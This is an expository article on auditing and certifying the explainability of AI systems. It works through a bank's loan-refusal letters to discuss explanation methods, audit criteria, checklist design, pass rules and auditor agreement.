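# Auditing and certifying the explainability of AI systems

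## What an explainability audit examines and what a certificate says

An explainability audit is a documented examination of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system lets particular people understand why it behaves as it does. The auditor compares the system, or the way an organisation builds and runs it, with criteria fixed beforehand, then gives a reasoned opinion. Based on that opinion, a certification body may issue a certificate, a formal statement that the system, process or organisation meets the criteria. The practice combines two older fields. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for finding out why a model produced a given output, and specialists in conformity assessment test, inspect and certify goods and organisations against stated requirements. Proposals for explainability auditing as a separate activity date back to at least 2021.

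A bank might, for example, score loan applications with a machine-learning model. The model takes 20 inputs, among them income, existing debt, recent missed payments and postcode, and estimates the probability that the applicant will default. The bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent and sends each refused applicant a letter with the main reasons, as the law in some countries requires. One applicant, whose estimated risk is 18 per cent, reads that her debts are too high for her income and that she has missed payments. An auditor of the bank's explainability has to establish what the letter is meant to achieve and then find out whether it achieves it.

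### Rationales and justifications

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* provides a vocabulary for this. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the technical specification in September 2025, but the definitions below follow the wording of the March 2025 draft. The draft defines explainability as the property that lets "a given human audience" understand why an AI system behaves as it does. The audience matters because a scoring model can be explainable to a bank's statisticians but not to the people it scores. A system can also be explainable without a written explanation. If the bank replaced its model with a short list of rules, a reader could work out the reasons for its decisions from the rules.

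In this vocabulary, a reason is either a rationale or a justification. A rationale for a single decision identifies one or more causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification is enough information to choose that decision from the possible outcomes, "without assumption on the set of causes" that affected the process. An explanation expresses a rationale or a justification in a way that humans can understand.

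Suppose the model put the applicant at 18 per cent mostly because of her postcode, and her debts made little difference. The letter about her debts could still be a good justification, since a sensible loan officer might refuse her on that ground alone, but it would not be the rationale. She might spend a year paying down the debt, apply again and be refused again, and bank staff who read only the letters would not learn that postcodes were driving decisions. Yet the letter counts as an explanation under the ISO/IEC definition, so an auditor working from the criterion "the system provides an explanation for each refusal" would have to pass it.

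The criteria have to state whether they demand a justification or a rationale, because the two require different evidence. An auditor can check the justification for a loan decision with just the bank's lending policy and the applicant's file. Checking a rationale requires the model itself, or at least a way to rerun it with altered inputs.

Different readers also want different things from the same explanation. According to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025), data scientists judge an explanation by how fully it shows the actual decision criteria, while end users judge it by how well it helps them evaluate the decision. For data scientists, a good explanation of a wrong decision therefore exposes the fault at once. The paper also reports an ethical objection to simplified explanations that raise confidence in a system when readers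 cannot see the limits of the simplification. This objection applies to short letters only if they pass for complete explanations.

Transparency and auditability are easy to confuse with explainability. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) use transparency to mean the availability of information about a system's design, data and decisions, and auditability to mean a system's capacity to undergo independent evaluation, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. A bank that published its source code would be transparent, but few applicants would understand its decisions any better. If a bank kept meticulous logs but sent applicants letters that explained its decisions poorly, an auditor could evaluate the system and would find the explanations inadequate.

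### Where the bank's reasons come from

A model of this kind produces a score without reasons. The bank can get reasons from a post-hoc explanation, which comes from analysing the model after training. Two common methods are LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Both can produce local explanations, which concern a single decision, by giving each input a number.

To explain one refusal, the LIME software makes several thousand altered copies of the application, for example with slightly more income or one fewer missed payment, and runs each copy through the bank's model. It then fits a simple formula g, a weighted sum of the inputs, that approximates the model's scores for applications similar to the real one. It chooses g to minimise the total of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the model's score for copy z and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies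 that closely resemble the real application. There is usually a limit on how many inputs g may use. The inputs whose terms raise the estimated risk the most become the reasons in the letter.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who contributed to it. The players are the inputs, and the result is the gap between this applicant's score and the average score of a reference group. In a simplified case, only debt and missed payments matter, and the average risk in the reference group is 6 per cent. The model's average estimate is 9 per cent when only the applicant's debt is filled in, 8 per cent when only her missed payments are, and 18 per cent when both are. If debt is filled in first, it adds 3 points and missed payments add 9. If missed payments are filled in first, they add 2 points and debt adds 10. SHAP averages over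 the two orders, so debt gets 6.5 points and missed payments get 5.5, which together make up the 12 points between 6 and 18.

With n inputs the general formula for the share of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other inputs and v(S) is the average score when the model has only the inputs in S. For the bank's 20 inputs that means 524,288 sets for each input, so in practice the software samples them or exploits the structure of particular kinds of model. "Leaving an input open" also needs an interpretation. The usual one is to fill the gap with values from the reference group and average the scores. The bank therefore has to choose a reference group, and comparing the applicant with all applicants can yield different reasons from comparing her with successful ones.

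Neither method guarantees that its explanations are accurate. LIME's numbers describe the simple formula, which may fit the model badly. SHAP's numbers always add up to the right total, but they do so for any model and any reference group, so the correct sum doesn't show whether the letter names what mattered. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) argues that nothing built into these methods reveals whether the model uses the inputs they highlight. It also reports that explanations for nearly identical inputs often differed, and that the ranking of important inputs changed with the choice of method. Two applicants with almost the same finances could therefore receive different letters for reasons unrelated to their finances.

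### Auditing explanations and auditing with explanations

Auditors also use SHAP and similar methods for a different purpose, to look for bias or error in a model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes one such procedure, developed by Wang and colleagues. The auditor computes the SHAP numbers for every case and matches similar cases across protected groups, such as men and women with similar finances. A statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy measures how far apart the two groups' explanations are. A permutation test, which essentially shuffles the group labels many times, shows whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. A large gap suggests that the model reaches its decisions about similar people in different ways.

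*Explainable AI* (2026) compares certifying a system on performance alone with certifying it on both performance and explainability. It argues that using both gives a better understanding of why a model may fail and a chance to deal with biases before they do harm.

Both works use explanations to measure the model, whereas an explainability audit checks the explanations themselves. Explainability and fairness audits can therefore reach different results. A bank whose model treats men and women alike may still send letters that misstate the reasons for its decisions, and a bank with a biased model may send letters that report the bias accurately. The second bank could pass an explainability audit but should fail a fairness audit. A fairness audit that relies on explanations also needs them to be accurate, because an auditor who looks for bias using SHAP values that do not reflect the model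 will measure the wrong thing.

### The course of an audit

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) defines an audit as a process for obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. The auditor therefore needs the requirements before starting. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) turned this general definition into a procedure for AI, modelled on the financial audit. They had used the procedure in practice for New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software. It can be applied to the loan letters with little change.

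The auditor begins by setting the scope. At the bank, this means deciding which version of the model and which letters, applicants and months the audit will cover. The auditor uses questionnaires and staff interviews to gain a working understanding of how a score becomes a letter.

An audit then needs criteria, which Lam and colleagues describe as verifiable or observable conditions that allow an unambiguous opinion. A usable criterion might be that in at least 95 of 100 sampled refusals, resetting the first-listed input to the average applicant's value lowers the estimated risk more than resetting any input that the letter omits. "The letters are clear" would not qualify. Such criteria are harder to write for explainability than for a property such as accuracy. A June 2024 working draft of ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes*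 (2024) lists explainability among 25 properties that a certification scheme for AI might cover. The drafters noted that a property cannot be assessed for conformity unless it can be stated as specified requirements. The draft's annex had columns for common controls, assessment methods and reference standards, but the row for explainability was blank, as were all the others.

The next step is to collect evidence, which ISO (2026) defines as records, statements of fact or other information that are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. In Lam and colleagues' procedure, the bank submits documents, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion and then checks that their contents are true, for instance by watching the bank's staff repeat a computation. Here the staff might regenerate 50 old letters from the stored applications while the auditor watches.

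Auditors can also run the tests themselves, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment. They acknowledge that this guards better against rubber-stamping, but their procedure uses indirect verification, in which the organisation under audit runs the tests and the auditor judges their quality. Indirect verification is cheaper where the organisation has its own audit team, and an auditor who ran the tests may lack the distance to criticise them. The drawback for the loan letters is that the bank can choose which refusals to test and how to measure the result, unless the criteria forbid it.

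The auditor then decides whether the bank met each criterion and draws an overall conclusion. The report should state these decisions, the final outcome and the auditor's formal opinion, as well as what the audit did not cover and how much assurance the work supports. Lam and colleagues want at least part of the report published. In their procedure, any certificate comes last and indicates the outcome.

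### Who audits, and what the certificate covers

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) sorts audits by who conducts them. In an internal or first-party audit, the bank examines itself, either directly or through a consultant working under its control. In a customer or second-party audit, the examiner has an interest in the object being audited. For example, the bank might audit the software company that sold it the model. An independent or third-party auditor has no such interest. Regulators are harder to classify. The guidelines list statutory and regulatory audits as third-party, while the 2020 ISO/IEC vocabulary gives consumer-protection regulators as an example of a second party because they represent users.

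Verma and colleagues observe that outsiders trust internal audits less, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and rarely share the results. Independence is still a matter of degree. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor paid by the company it audits, if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

In ISO/IEC vocabulary, only an independent third party can certify, so a bank that vouches for its own letters is making a declaration. Even a third party's assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

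The body may certify a product, a process or a management system. A product certificate would cover a particular version of the bank's scoring system and the letters it generates. A process certificate would cover an activity, such as the bank's procedure for choosing and testing its explanation method. A management-system certificate covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and controls. The relevant standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC (2025) sets out rules for the independent bodies that certify organisations against it. A bank with that certificate has shown that it manages AI in an orderly way, but it could have obtained the certificate without anyone comparing its letters with the model.

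Commenters on the June 2024 draft already disagreed about how much weight the management certificate deserves. Some thought the strongest basis for trust was to certify the system and the organisation together. Others replied that under a management system an organisation sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, which may fall short of what outsiders would accept. This objection is persuasive in the loan case, because a bank could set itself the objective of sending every letter within ten days and meet it even if the letters were wrong.

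A certificate that called a system "explainable" without further details would therefore tell the applicant almost nothing. In the same draft, ISO/IEC proposed that a certificate for an AI system identify the system and the requirements it meets, the intended purpose and users, any excluded uses, and the dates of issue and expiry. Even identifying the system takes some work, since the bank's might end at the score, the SHAP software, the letter template or the employee who answers applicants' complaints by telephone. According to a standards proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the ISO/IEC framework for certification schemes does not define how to describe the object under assessment. A separate ISO/IEC standard, *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment* (2026), would define this, but it was still at the proposal stage in July 2026.

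### Four answers to what the auditor should examine

None of this settles where the auditor of the loan letters should look, and there are four main answers.

An auditor can examine the bank's process by reading its records of how it decided what applicants need to know, why it chose SHAP over LIME, who tested the letters and what happened when a test failed. This suits existing audit practice, which relies heavily on documents, but a bank with good records may still send applicants bad letters.

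On another view, the auditor should measure the explanations themselves, checking whether the listed reasons match what moves the score and whether they stay the same when an applicant's income changes by a few pounds. A threshold can then turn the numerical results into a pass or a fail.

A third group would involve refused applicants. Explainability means that a given audience understands the reasons for a decision, so the auditor should find out whether these applicants do, perhaps by asking them what change would have altered the decision. A letter can name the right input and still mislead an applicant who thinks "debt ratio" means the total she owes.

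The remaining answer is that the auditor should examine the model and its behaviour, because explanations are the wrong thing to certify. On this view, the bank should either use a model that a person can read and follow or show by testing that its decisions are accurate and fair. A well-written letter would not meet either requirement.

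## How a list of explanation dimensions becomes a checklist

Someone has to write the criteria before an auditor can examine any of these four things. Many of the criteria draw on published lists of the qualities that explanations should have. Langer and colleagues (2021) compiled one specifically for explainability audits. They call each quality a dimension and sort the dimensions by discipline, because they think no single discipline can define everything such an audit should require.

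Four of the dimensions are technical. Functional explainability means that people can gain some insight into the system, through its own structure or added methods such as SHAP. Faithful explainability, or fidelity, means that the information accurately describes the decision process. Interactive explainability means that explanations can adapt to what different readers need. The explainability trade-off arises where a more explainable system would be less accurate or efficient, and Langer and colleagues want the auditor to check the developer's reasons for the choice made.

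Four psychological dimensions concern the reader. Understandability means that the information helps people understand how the system decides. Context-dependency means that the information suits their goals in the situation. For example, a doctor studying a diagnosis wants more detail than one choosing a treatment under time pressure. Usability means that people can easily get the information. Honesty means that the information does not deceive or manipulate them. Langer and colleagues expect conflict over honesty because the organisation using a system may want explanations that steer people's behaviour.

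The three ethical dimensions are responsibility, non-discrimination and a moral right to explanation. Responsibility means that a human decision-maker knows enough to decide responsibly, and that others can work out who is answerable. Non-discrimination means that people can find out whether a protected attribute such as race or gender affected a decision, even indirectly. The moral right to explanation requires giving people enough information to contest a decision.

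Langer and colleagues also list legal requirements from the EU's data protection regulation, its Cybersecurity Act and the then-proposed AI Act, such as the conditions under which an organisation may lawfully process personal data. These requirements mostly concern the system as a whole, so a bank can process data lawfully and still send letters that no applicant understands.

They offered the dimensions as a rough starting point for a checklist and left the auditing procedure to later work. For example, their question about understandability is whether the information helps people understand the system's decisions better. To answer it for the loan letters, an auditor would have to decide which people to consider, how much better they must understand the decisions, and how to test whether they do.

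### Where the published lists agree and conflict

Other lists vary in length because they serve different readers. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) sets out 36 requirements for people who build or choose explanation methods, from the types of data a method can handle to the privacy risks of its explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) condenses the research literature into 12 properties, called the "Co-12" because their names all begin with "Co". *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes four principles: a system should give reasons, its audience should understand them, they should reflect how it actually reached the output, and it should operate only where it was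 designed to and when it is sufficiently confident.

All of these lists include fidelity, under the name soundness, correctness or explanation accuracy. Nauta and colleagues carefully distinguish it from coherence, their term for how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe. They cite an experiment in which heatmaps meant to explain image classifiers looked very similar to the output of a simple edge detector. The maps looked sensible because edges trace the outlines of objects, so an observer could have mistaken them for evidence about the classifier. The letter about the applicant's debts is plausible in the same way, because people expect a bank to care about debt.

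Researchers sometimes use the same word for different properties. Nauta and colleagues define completeness as how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers, while Sokol and Flach define it as how well an explanation carries over to similar cases. A letter giving the SHAP numbers for all 20 inputs would do well on the first definition, because it accounts fully for one applicant's score, but poorly on the second, because those numbers don't explain a similar applicant's score.

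Some qualities also conflict with each other. Phillips and colleagues note that a detailed explanation may be accurate but useless to some readers, while a short one may be clear but leave out much of the process. They therefore let the measure of accuracy vary with the audience. Sokol and Flach want explanations to fit what readers already know but also to contain something surprising. They accept that many of their requirements cannot be met at once and that which ones to relax depends on the application.

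The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) organised its standard 7001-2021 by audience. *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) defines measurable levels of transparency. *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper on the draft, lists five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each has its own scale from 0 to 5. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that an organisation can use the scales to assess an existing system or to set a target before building one. A refused loan applicant fits none of the groups well. She does not operate the system, and "bystander" does not describe her well because the system is scoring her.

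ISO/IEC's 2025 specification on explainability, the source of the definitions of rationale and justification, adds time as a dimension. Its life-cycle clauses cover a system from inception through monitoring and re-evaluation to retirement. It also lists properties of the need for an explanation, including the audience's expertise and the depth required. An annex in the draft has a heading for excessive persuasion, a concern close to honesty.

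The most demanding list comes from Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), who derive nine requirements for systems that explain themselves in *In Terms of Explainability*. These include understandability, correctness, timing (before, during or after the event) and the system's ability to model its user and surroundings. They then redefine an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps someone understand. The letter about debts is an explanation under the ISO/IEC definition, which accepts justifications, but not under theirs if postcode drove the score. Their correctness requirement is hard for a bank to meet, because explanations must be deduced from provably correct models of the system and its context, whereas SHAP software usually estimates its numbers from samples. Their evidence is also thin, since they checked the requirements against two traffic-management scenarios,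 and they say that the set is incomplete.

| List | Common ground | Main conflict | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Fidelity, understandability, fit to the reader | Includes discrimination and data protection, which Nauta and colleagues exclude | Robustness, length, limits of the system's competence |
| Sokol and Flach | Fidelity, audience, brevity | Completeness means carrying over to similar cases | Deliberate deception by the organisation |
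| Nauta and colleagues | Fidelity, robustness, relevance to the user | Completeness means covering the model's behaviour | Fairness, safety and privacy, by choice |
| Phillips and colleagues | Fidelity, understandability | Accuracy may vary with the audience | Robustness, honesty and non-discrimination as principles |
| IEEE 7001, by Winfield and colleagues | Different audiences need different information | Grades transparency by audience, not by quality | A separate group for people the system makes decisions about |
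| ISO/IEC | Audience, completeness, depth | A justification can count as an explanation | Pass marks, since it offers guidance |
| Leue and colleagues | Fidelity, understandability, scope | Incorrect information is never an explanation | Honesty, non-discrimination, privacy |

Only Langer and colleagues list honesty and non-discrimination as separate dimensions. An auditor using the longer technical lists could examine an explanation method thoroughly without asking whether the bank uses it to mislead people.

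### A worked-out version from Germany

The scheme from VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, takes this conversion further than any of these lists. It is modelled on the energy labels of household appliances and gives grades from A to G for categories such as transparency and fairness (VDE, 2022). *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out the details as VDE SPEC 90012. Its contributors came from companies such as Siemens, BASF and SAP and from several universities.

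VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general concern such as transparency. Criteria specify what fulfils the value. The criteria for transparency are documentation of the data, documentation of the system's operation, intelligibility, and access for outsiders. An indicator is a question that helps an assessor judge a criterion. Observables are the possible answers, each with a grade.

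Intelligibility has four indicators: whether the developer chose the most intelligible model that could do the job, how explainable the system is, whether the interface informs users adequately, and whether the explanations inform affected persons adequately. An A for explainability requires an interface that details the decision process and an application that people can interpret as a whole. A system earns a C if the interface shows the most relevant inputs and roughly how they interact, a D if interpretation happens after the event and only experts can do it, and a G if no means of interpretation are known.

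Hauschke and Hildebrandt quote an earlier report on AI ethics to stress that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. Each step down involves deciding what matters, so two competent groups could start from "transparency" and finish with different questions.

None of the specification's four indicators checks whether an explanation matches what the model did. The indicator for affected persons gives its top grade, an A, to explanations designed with their feedback, for example after tests with the groups concerned. The bank could earn that A by testing its loan letters on applicants, even if the letters cited debts when postcodes drove the decisions. The specification also sets no minimum grade. It leaves that to companies, users and public bodies, so a certifier who adopted it would have to set the pass mark.

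### Eight steps from a dimension to an item

Turning a dimension into a checklist item takes eight decisions. This section works through them for the loan letters, using five dimensions: fidelity, understandability, context-dependency, honesty and non-discrimination. The thresholds are illustrative, and anyone running a real scheme would have to justify their own.

1. Name the audience and its purpose. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, treats poor explanations for users and affected persons as one risk and poor transparency for experts as another. The letters are for refused applicants, who may want to correct a mistake in their data, contest the decision or improve their chances next time. For non-discrimination, the audience also includes anyone who helps them complain. All of these people need a rationale and not merely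 a justification.

2. Select the dimensions. Fidelity follows from the need for a rationale, and understandability from the definition of explainability. Context-dependency covers the applicants' different purposes. Honesty is there because the bank benefits from fewer complaints, and non-discrimination because postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Usability matters less for a one-page letter. A real bank should probably add robustness as well, since similar applicants can receive different reasons.

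3. Write a requirement. It should be a sentence that could turn out to be false of a particular letter. "The letters are faithful" becomes "the first reason in the letter is an input that mattered more than any input the letter omits". For understandability, readers must be able to tell which change would help them most. For context-dependency, each letter must serve the purposes named at the start. Honesty needs a list of prohibited practices, such as calling a decision final when the applicant can ask for a review. Non-discrimination needs care, because an explainability audit does not establish whether the model discriminates. The requirement is that the letter mentions postcode, or any other input that may stand in for a protected attribute, whenever it raised the estimated risk noticeably.

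4. Choose an indicator. The name of a dimension does not determine how to measure it. Nauta and colleagues define coherence as agreement with prior knowledge, yet *EXCODER* (2026), a study of explanations for time-series classifiers that adopts their scheme, assesses coherence by whether different explanation methods agree. For fidelity, the auditor can reset inputs and watch the score. Understandability calls for asking applicants a question with a known right answer. Context-dependency gets a scale from 0 to 3, honesty a count of prohibited practices, and non-discrimination a count of missing postcodes.

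5. State acceptable evidence. In the review by Nauta and colleagues of 312 papers that introduced explanation methods, one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable. The bank should not be able to pass in the same way, so the auditor draws the letters at random from all refusals. Fidelity and non-discrimination also require reruns of the version of the model that made the decisions. For understandability, the evidence is the answers of recently refused applicants, and bank staff do not count as substitutes. For context-dependency, the auditor compares each letter with the application file. Honesty calls for the drafting records too, because the bank may have tested several wordings and kept the one that produced the fewest complaints.

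6. Set a pass rule. A rule based on a sample makes mistakes at a known rate. Suppose fidelity requires 95 correct letters out of 100. A bank whose letters are right 90 per cent of the time will still pass about 6 audits in 100. A bank at exactly 95 per cent will fail about 38 in 100, and one at 97 per cent about 8. With 1,000 letters and the same threshold, the errors at 90 and 97 per cent almost disappear. A bank at exactly 95 per cent will then fail about 46 audits in 100, however, because it sits right on the threshold. Understandability gets a lower threshold, because some readers will misread any letter. Leue and colleagues require an explanation to help any representative of the target group, which taken literally would mean all of them. Context-dependency needs a minimum level. For honesty and non-discrimination the rule is zero breaches, since a bank should not have an allowance for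 deceiving people or hiding the role of postcode.

7. Assign a checker. A statistician can check fidelity, and a researcher with experience of user studies can check understandability. Two auditors grade context-dependency separately. Honesty needs two readers as well, one of them from consumer protection. For non-discrimination, the statistician needs a lawyer to say which inputs might stand in for protected attributes. Sokol and Flach think that the people who design and program an explanation method are best placed to describe it. At the bank, those people can supply evidence but should not judge it.

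8. Decide how the items combine. A critical item is one that the bank must pass whatever its other results. Fidelity, understandability, honesty and non-discrimination are critical here. A letter that fails on context-dependency is less useful but does not mislead anyone, so the auditor can report the failure and set a date for correcting it.

| Dimension | Requirement | Indicator and evidence | Pass rule | Checker | If the bank fails |
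|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The first reason mattered more than any input the letter omits | Reruns of 100 random refusals: resetting the first-listed input to the average applicant's value lowers the risk more than resetting any omitted input | At least 95 of 100 | Statistician | No certificate |
| Understandability | Applicants can tell what would help them most | 100 recently refused applicants read their own letters and choose from five changes the one that would lower their estimated risk most | At least 80 of 100 | User-study researcher | No certificate |
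| Context-dependency | The letter helps applicants to correct data, contest and reapply | 100 random letters, compared with the files. Level 0: same text for everyone. Level 1: the applicant's own reasons. Level 2: also how to contest, the data used and, where possible, a change within her power. Level 3: also a way to ask about omitted inputs | Level 2 or higher in at least 95 of 100 | Two auditors, separately | Correction by a set date |
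| Honesty | The letter does not deceive or steer the applicant | The same 100 letters and the drafting records, checked for false finality, partial reasons that pass for complete ones, undisclosed sales advice and discouragement of complaints | No confirmed breach | Two auditors, one from consumer protection | No certificate |
| Non-discrimination | The letter names any possible stand-in for a protected attribute that mattered | 50 refusals in which resetting such an input lowers the risk by at least 2 percentage points | All 50 letters name it | Statistician and lawyer | No certificate |

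The items overlap less than they seem to. A letter can pass on fidelity because it correctly names debt as the most important factor, yet fail on non-discrimination because it omits postcode, the third most important. It can name both and still fail on honesty if it recommends the bank's own consolidation loan without mentioning that the bank profits from it. The context-dependency item needs the words "where possible" because, as Sokol and Flach note, an applicant can pay back a loan but cannot change her age.

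### How averaging hides a failure

A scheme could instead score every item and average the results. Suppose the bank scores 20 out of 100 for fidelity, 95 for understandability, 90 for context-dependency, 90 for honesty and 85 for non-discrimination. The average is 76, so with a pass mark of 70 the bank is certified, even though its clear, well-designed letters usually give the wrong main reason.

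Extra weight for fidelity helps only while the list is short. If fidelity counts double, the average falls to about 67 and the bank fails. But if the list gains five easy items on which the bank scores 90, such as whether it archives the letters, the weighted average rises to 77 and the bank passes again with the same letters.

The German specification has the same problem in milder form. It converts grades A to G into scores from 0 to 6, averages the indicator scores within each criterion and rounds the result, then averages and rounds the criterion scores to grade the value. A bank could get an A on every transparency indicator except explanations for affected persons, where it gets a G because its explanations take no account of the people it refuses. Its intelligibility score would be (0 + 0 + 0 + 6) / 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2, a C. Its transparency score would then be (0 + 0 + 2 +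 0) / 4 = 0.5, which rounds to 1, a B.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt provide a partial remedy. They mark some indicators as negative anchors, and a G on any of these gives the criterion a G. An A on a positive anchor gives the criterion an A, and assessors may skip certain indicators that do not apply. None of the intelligibility indicators is an anchor. If explanations for affected persons were a negative anchor, intelligibility would get a G, but the specification has no anchors at the level of values, so transparency would average 6 / 4 = 1.5 and get a C. A scheme has to carry a critical failure through every level to the final verdict to keep it from disappearing.

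A scheme should have few critical items and use larger samples for them, because each one adds a chance that a bank that deserves to pass will fail through bad luck. If that chance is 5 per cent for each item and the items are independent, the bank will fail at least one of five critical items about 23 per cent of the time, and at least one of 12 about 46 per cent of the time.

### Whether two auditors reach the same verdict

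A checklist is supposed to make the audit's result depend on the bank, not the auditor. The simplest test is to give two auditors the same 100 letters and compare their answers. Suppose that, on honesty, both pass 85 letters and both fail 3, so they agree on 88. The first auditor alone fails another 5, and the second alone fails the remaining 7.

That sounds better than it is, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for that:

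κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first auditor passes 92 per cent of the letters and the second 90 per cent. By chance they would both pass 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8 per cent and both fail 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8 per cent, so chance agreement is 83.6 per cent. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa tends to be low when failures are rare, so it is best to report the counts as well. Here the auditors failed 15 letters between them and agreed on 3. For graded items such as context-dependency, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between levels 1 and 2 as smaller than one between 0 and 3.

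Both auditors would still fail the bank under the rule of no breaches, but they would give it quite different lists of letters to fix, so agreement on the verdict can hide disagreement about the reasons. Auditors can also reach different verdicts without either making an error. If the bank's letters are right exactly 95 per cent of the time and each auditor draws a separate sample to test fidelity, one will pass the bank and the other will fail it in about 47 per cent of cases.

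A certification body therefore needs two tests. Giving auditors identical evidence shows whether they read the items in the same way, and poor agreement is a reason to rewrite an item or train the auditors better. Having separate teams audit the same systems from scratch tests the whole procedure, but it is expensive and takes perhaps several dozen systems, since one bank yields only one pair of verdicts. High agreement would not prove that the items are good, because auditors can also agree perfectly on a poor item, such as whether a letter contains three reasons.

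### Dimensions that resist a yes or no

Nauta and colleagues hold that explainability is a matter of degree and that evaluators should report how far an explanation has each property. But certification ends in a yes or a no. A checklist may reduce complex qualities to crude questions, and auditors may end up checking whatever is easiest to count.

*IEEE P7001* concedes that transparency is not a physical property like energy consumption. The standard, IEEE 7001, therefore sets a series of testable thresholds. After an accident, for instance, these range from an investigator being unable to discover any of the factors behind it to being able to reconstruct a detailed timeline. Levels work well when each one describes something an assessor can look for. The scale for context-dependency meets this condition, because an auditor can see whether a letter includes the data used.

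Even with graded levels, assessors must make a yes-or-no decision at the boundary between two grades. Under the German specification, one assessor might give the bank's SHAP software a C because it shows the most relevant inputs, while another might give it a D because only the bank's statisticians can use it. If the certifier requires a C, certification depends on which interpretation the assessor chooses. A scale can also rank the wrong thing, for example by giving explanations better grades for consulting affected persons than for informing them.

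Honesty is harder to grade because it is unclear what a half-honest letter would be, so a reasoned judgement works better. Sokol and Flach argue that some properties have no single correct answer but are still worth discussing critically. They were writing about voluntary fact sheets, though, where nobody loses a certificate if the discussion is inconclusive. In an audit, the judgement needs a list of breaches fixed in advance, written reasons for each finding, a second reader, and a way for the bank to dispute the result. With these safeguards, honesty is a usable requirement even though no instrument measures it.

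The explainability trade-off is harder to audit. An auditor can confirm that the bank compared its model with a short list of rules and that the rules misjudged 300 more applicants in every 10,000. But these numbers don't show whether readable rules would have been worth the extra errors. The auditor can require the bank to give its reasons and to consider the applicants' interests, but reasonable auditors may still disagree about whether the reasons are good enough.

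The objection therefore holds for some dimensions. If trained auditors keep reaching different conclusions from the same evidence, the certifier should remove the dimension from the pass rule and publish the auditors' opinions alongside the certificate. Auditors can likewise assess only part of the moral right to explanation. They can check whether a letter gives an applicant enough to contest the decision, but whoever writes the scheme has to decide whether the bank owes her that.

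## The view that auditors should certify the process

Standards bodies and commercial certifiers mostly want auditors to examine the process. For the loan letters, that means examining how the bank chose, tested and documented its explanations. The auditor would not have to score the letters on a scale that also works for every other system.

Their main argument is that people need very different things from explanations. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, gives several examples in its *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, better known as the AI Assessment Catalogue. Someone dictating a message hardly needs to know why the software misheard a word, while a doctor reading a scan needs to see which tissue the model reacted to. A heat map that helps the doctor may mean little to the patient. At a door with face recognition, a list of the facial features behind a refusal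 would not help the guard, who can look at the person, but a score common to all systems might reward the door system for producing the list. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) likewise holds that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

Explanation methods also change faster than certification rules. The catalogue's list of methods dates from 2021, and it calls its account of the field a snapshot. A rule that requires developers to compare current methods and defend their choice could therefore outlast one that prescribes SHAP. Auditing a procedure also covers more than auditing a sample. A hundred letters from March show only how the bank explained its decisions that month. If staff must retest the letters after every change to the model, an auditor has some reason to trust those from June as well.

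### What certifiers could audit in 2022

Certifiers also had a practical reason to start with procedures. In October 2021 the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies, the research institute Fraunhofer HHI and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British standards body with the same initials) held a workshop on auditing AI. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) summarized the ten talks in a table called the Certification Readiness Matrix.

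The rows of the matrix were the stages in a system's life and its surroundings. The columns were seven aspects, including security, traceability, risk management, and interpretability and explainability (counted as one). Cell scores ranged from 0 (no auditability) to 10 (full auditability). The group scored the applications from the talks and kept the highest score in each cell, so the matrix showed the best auditability possible.

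Traceability and risk management scored well because auditors could adapt methods they already had. Interpretability was among the aspects that needed the most work, and Berghoff and colleagues thought breakthroughs towards full auditability were unlikely in the near future. They based the scores on experience and intuition, and warned readers not to overrate them. They planned to write scoring rules within a year and then update the matrix, but neither the rules nor an update seems to have appeared.

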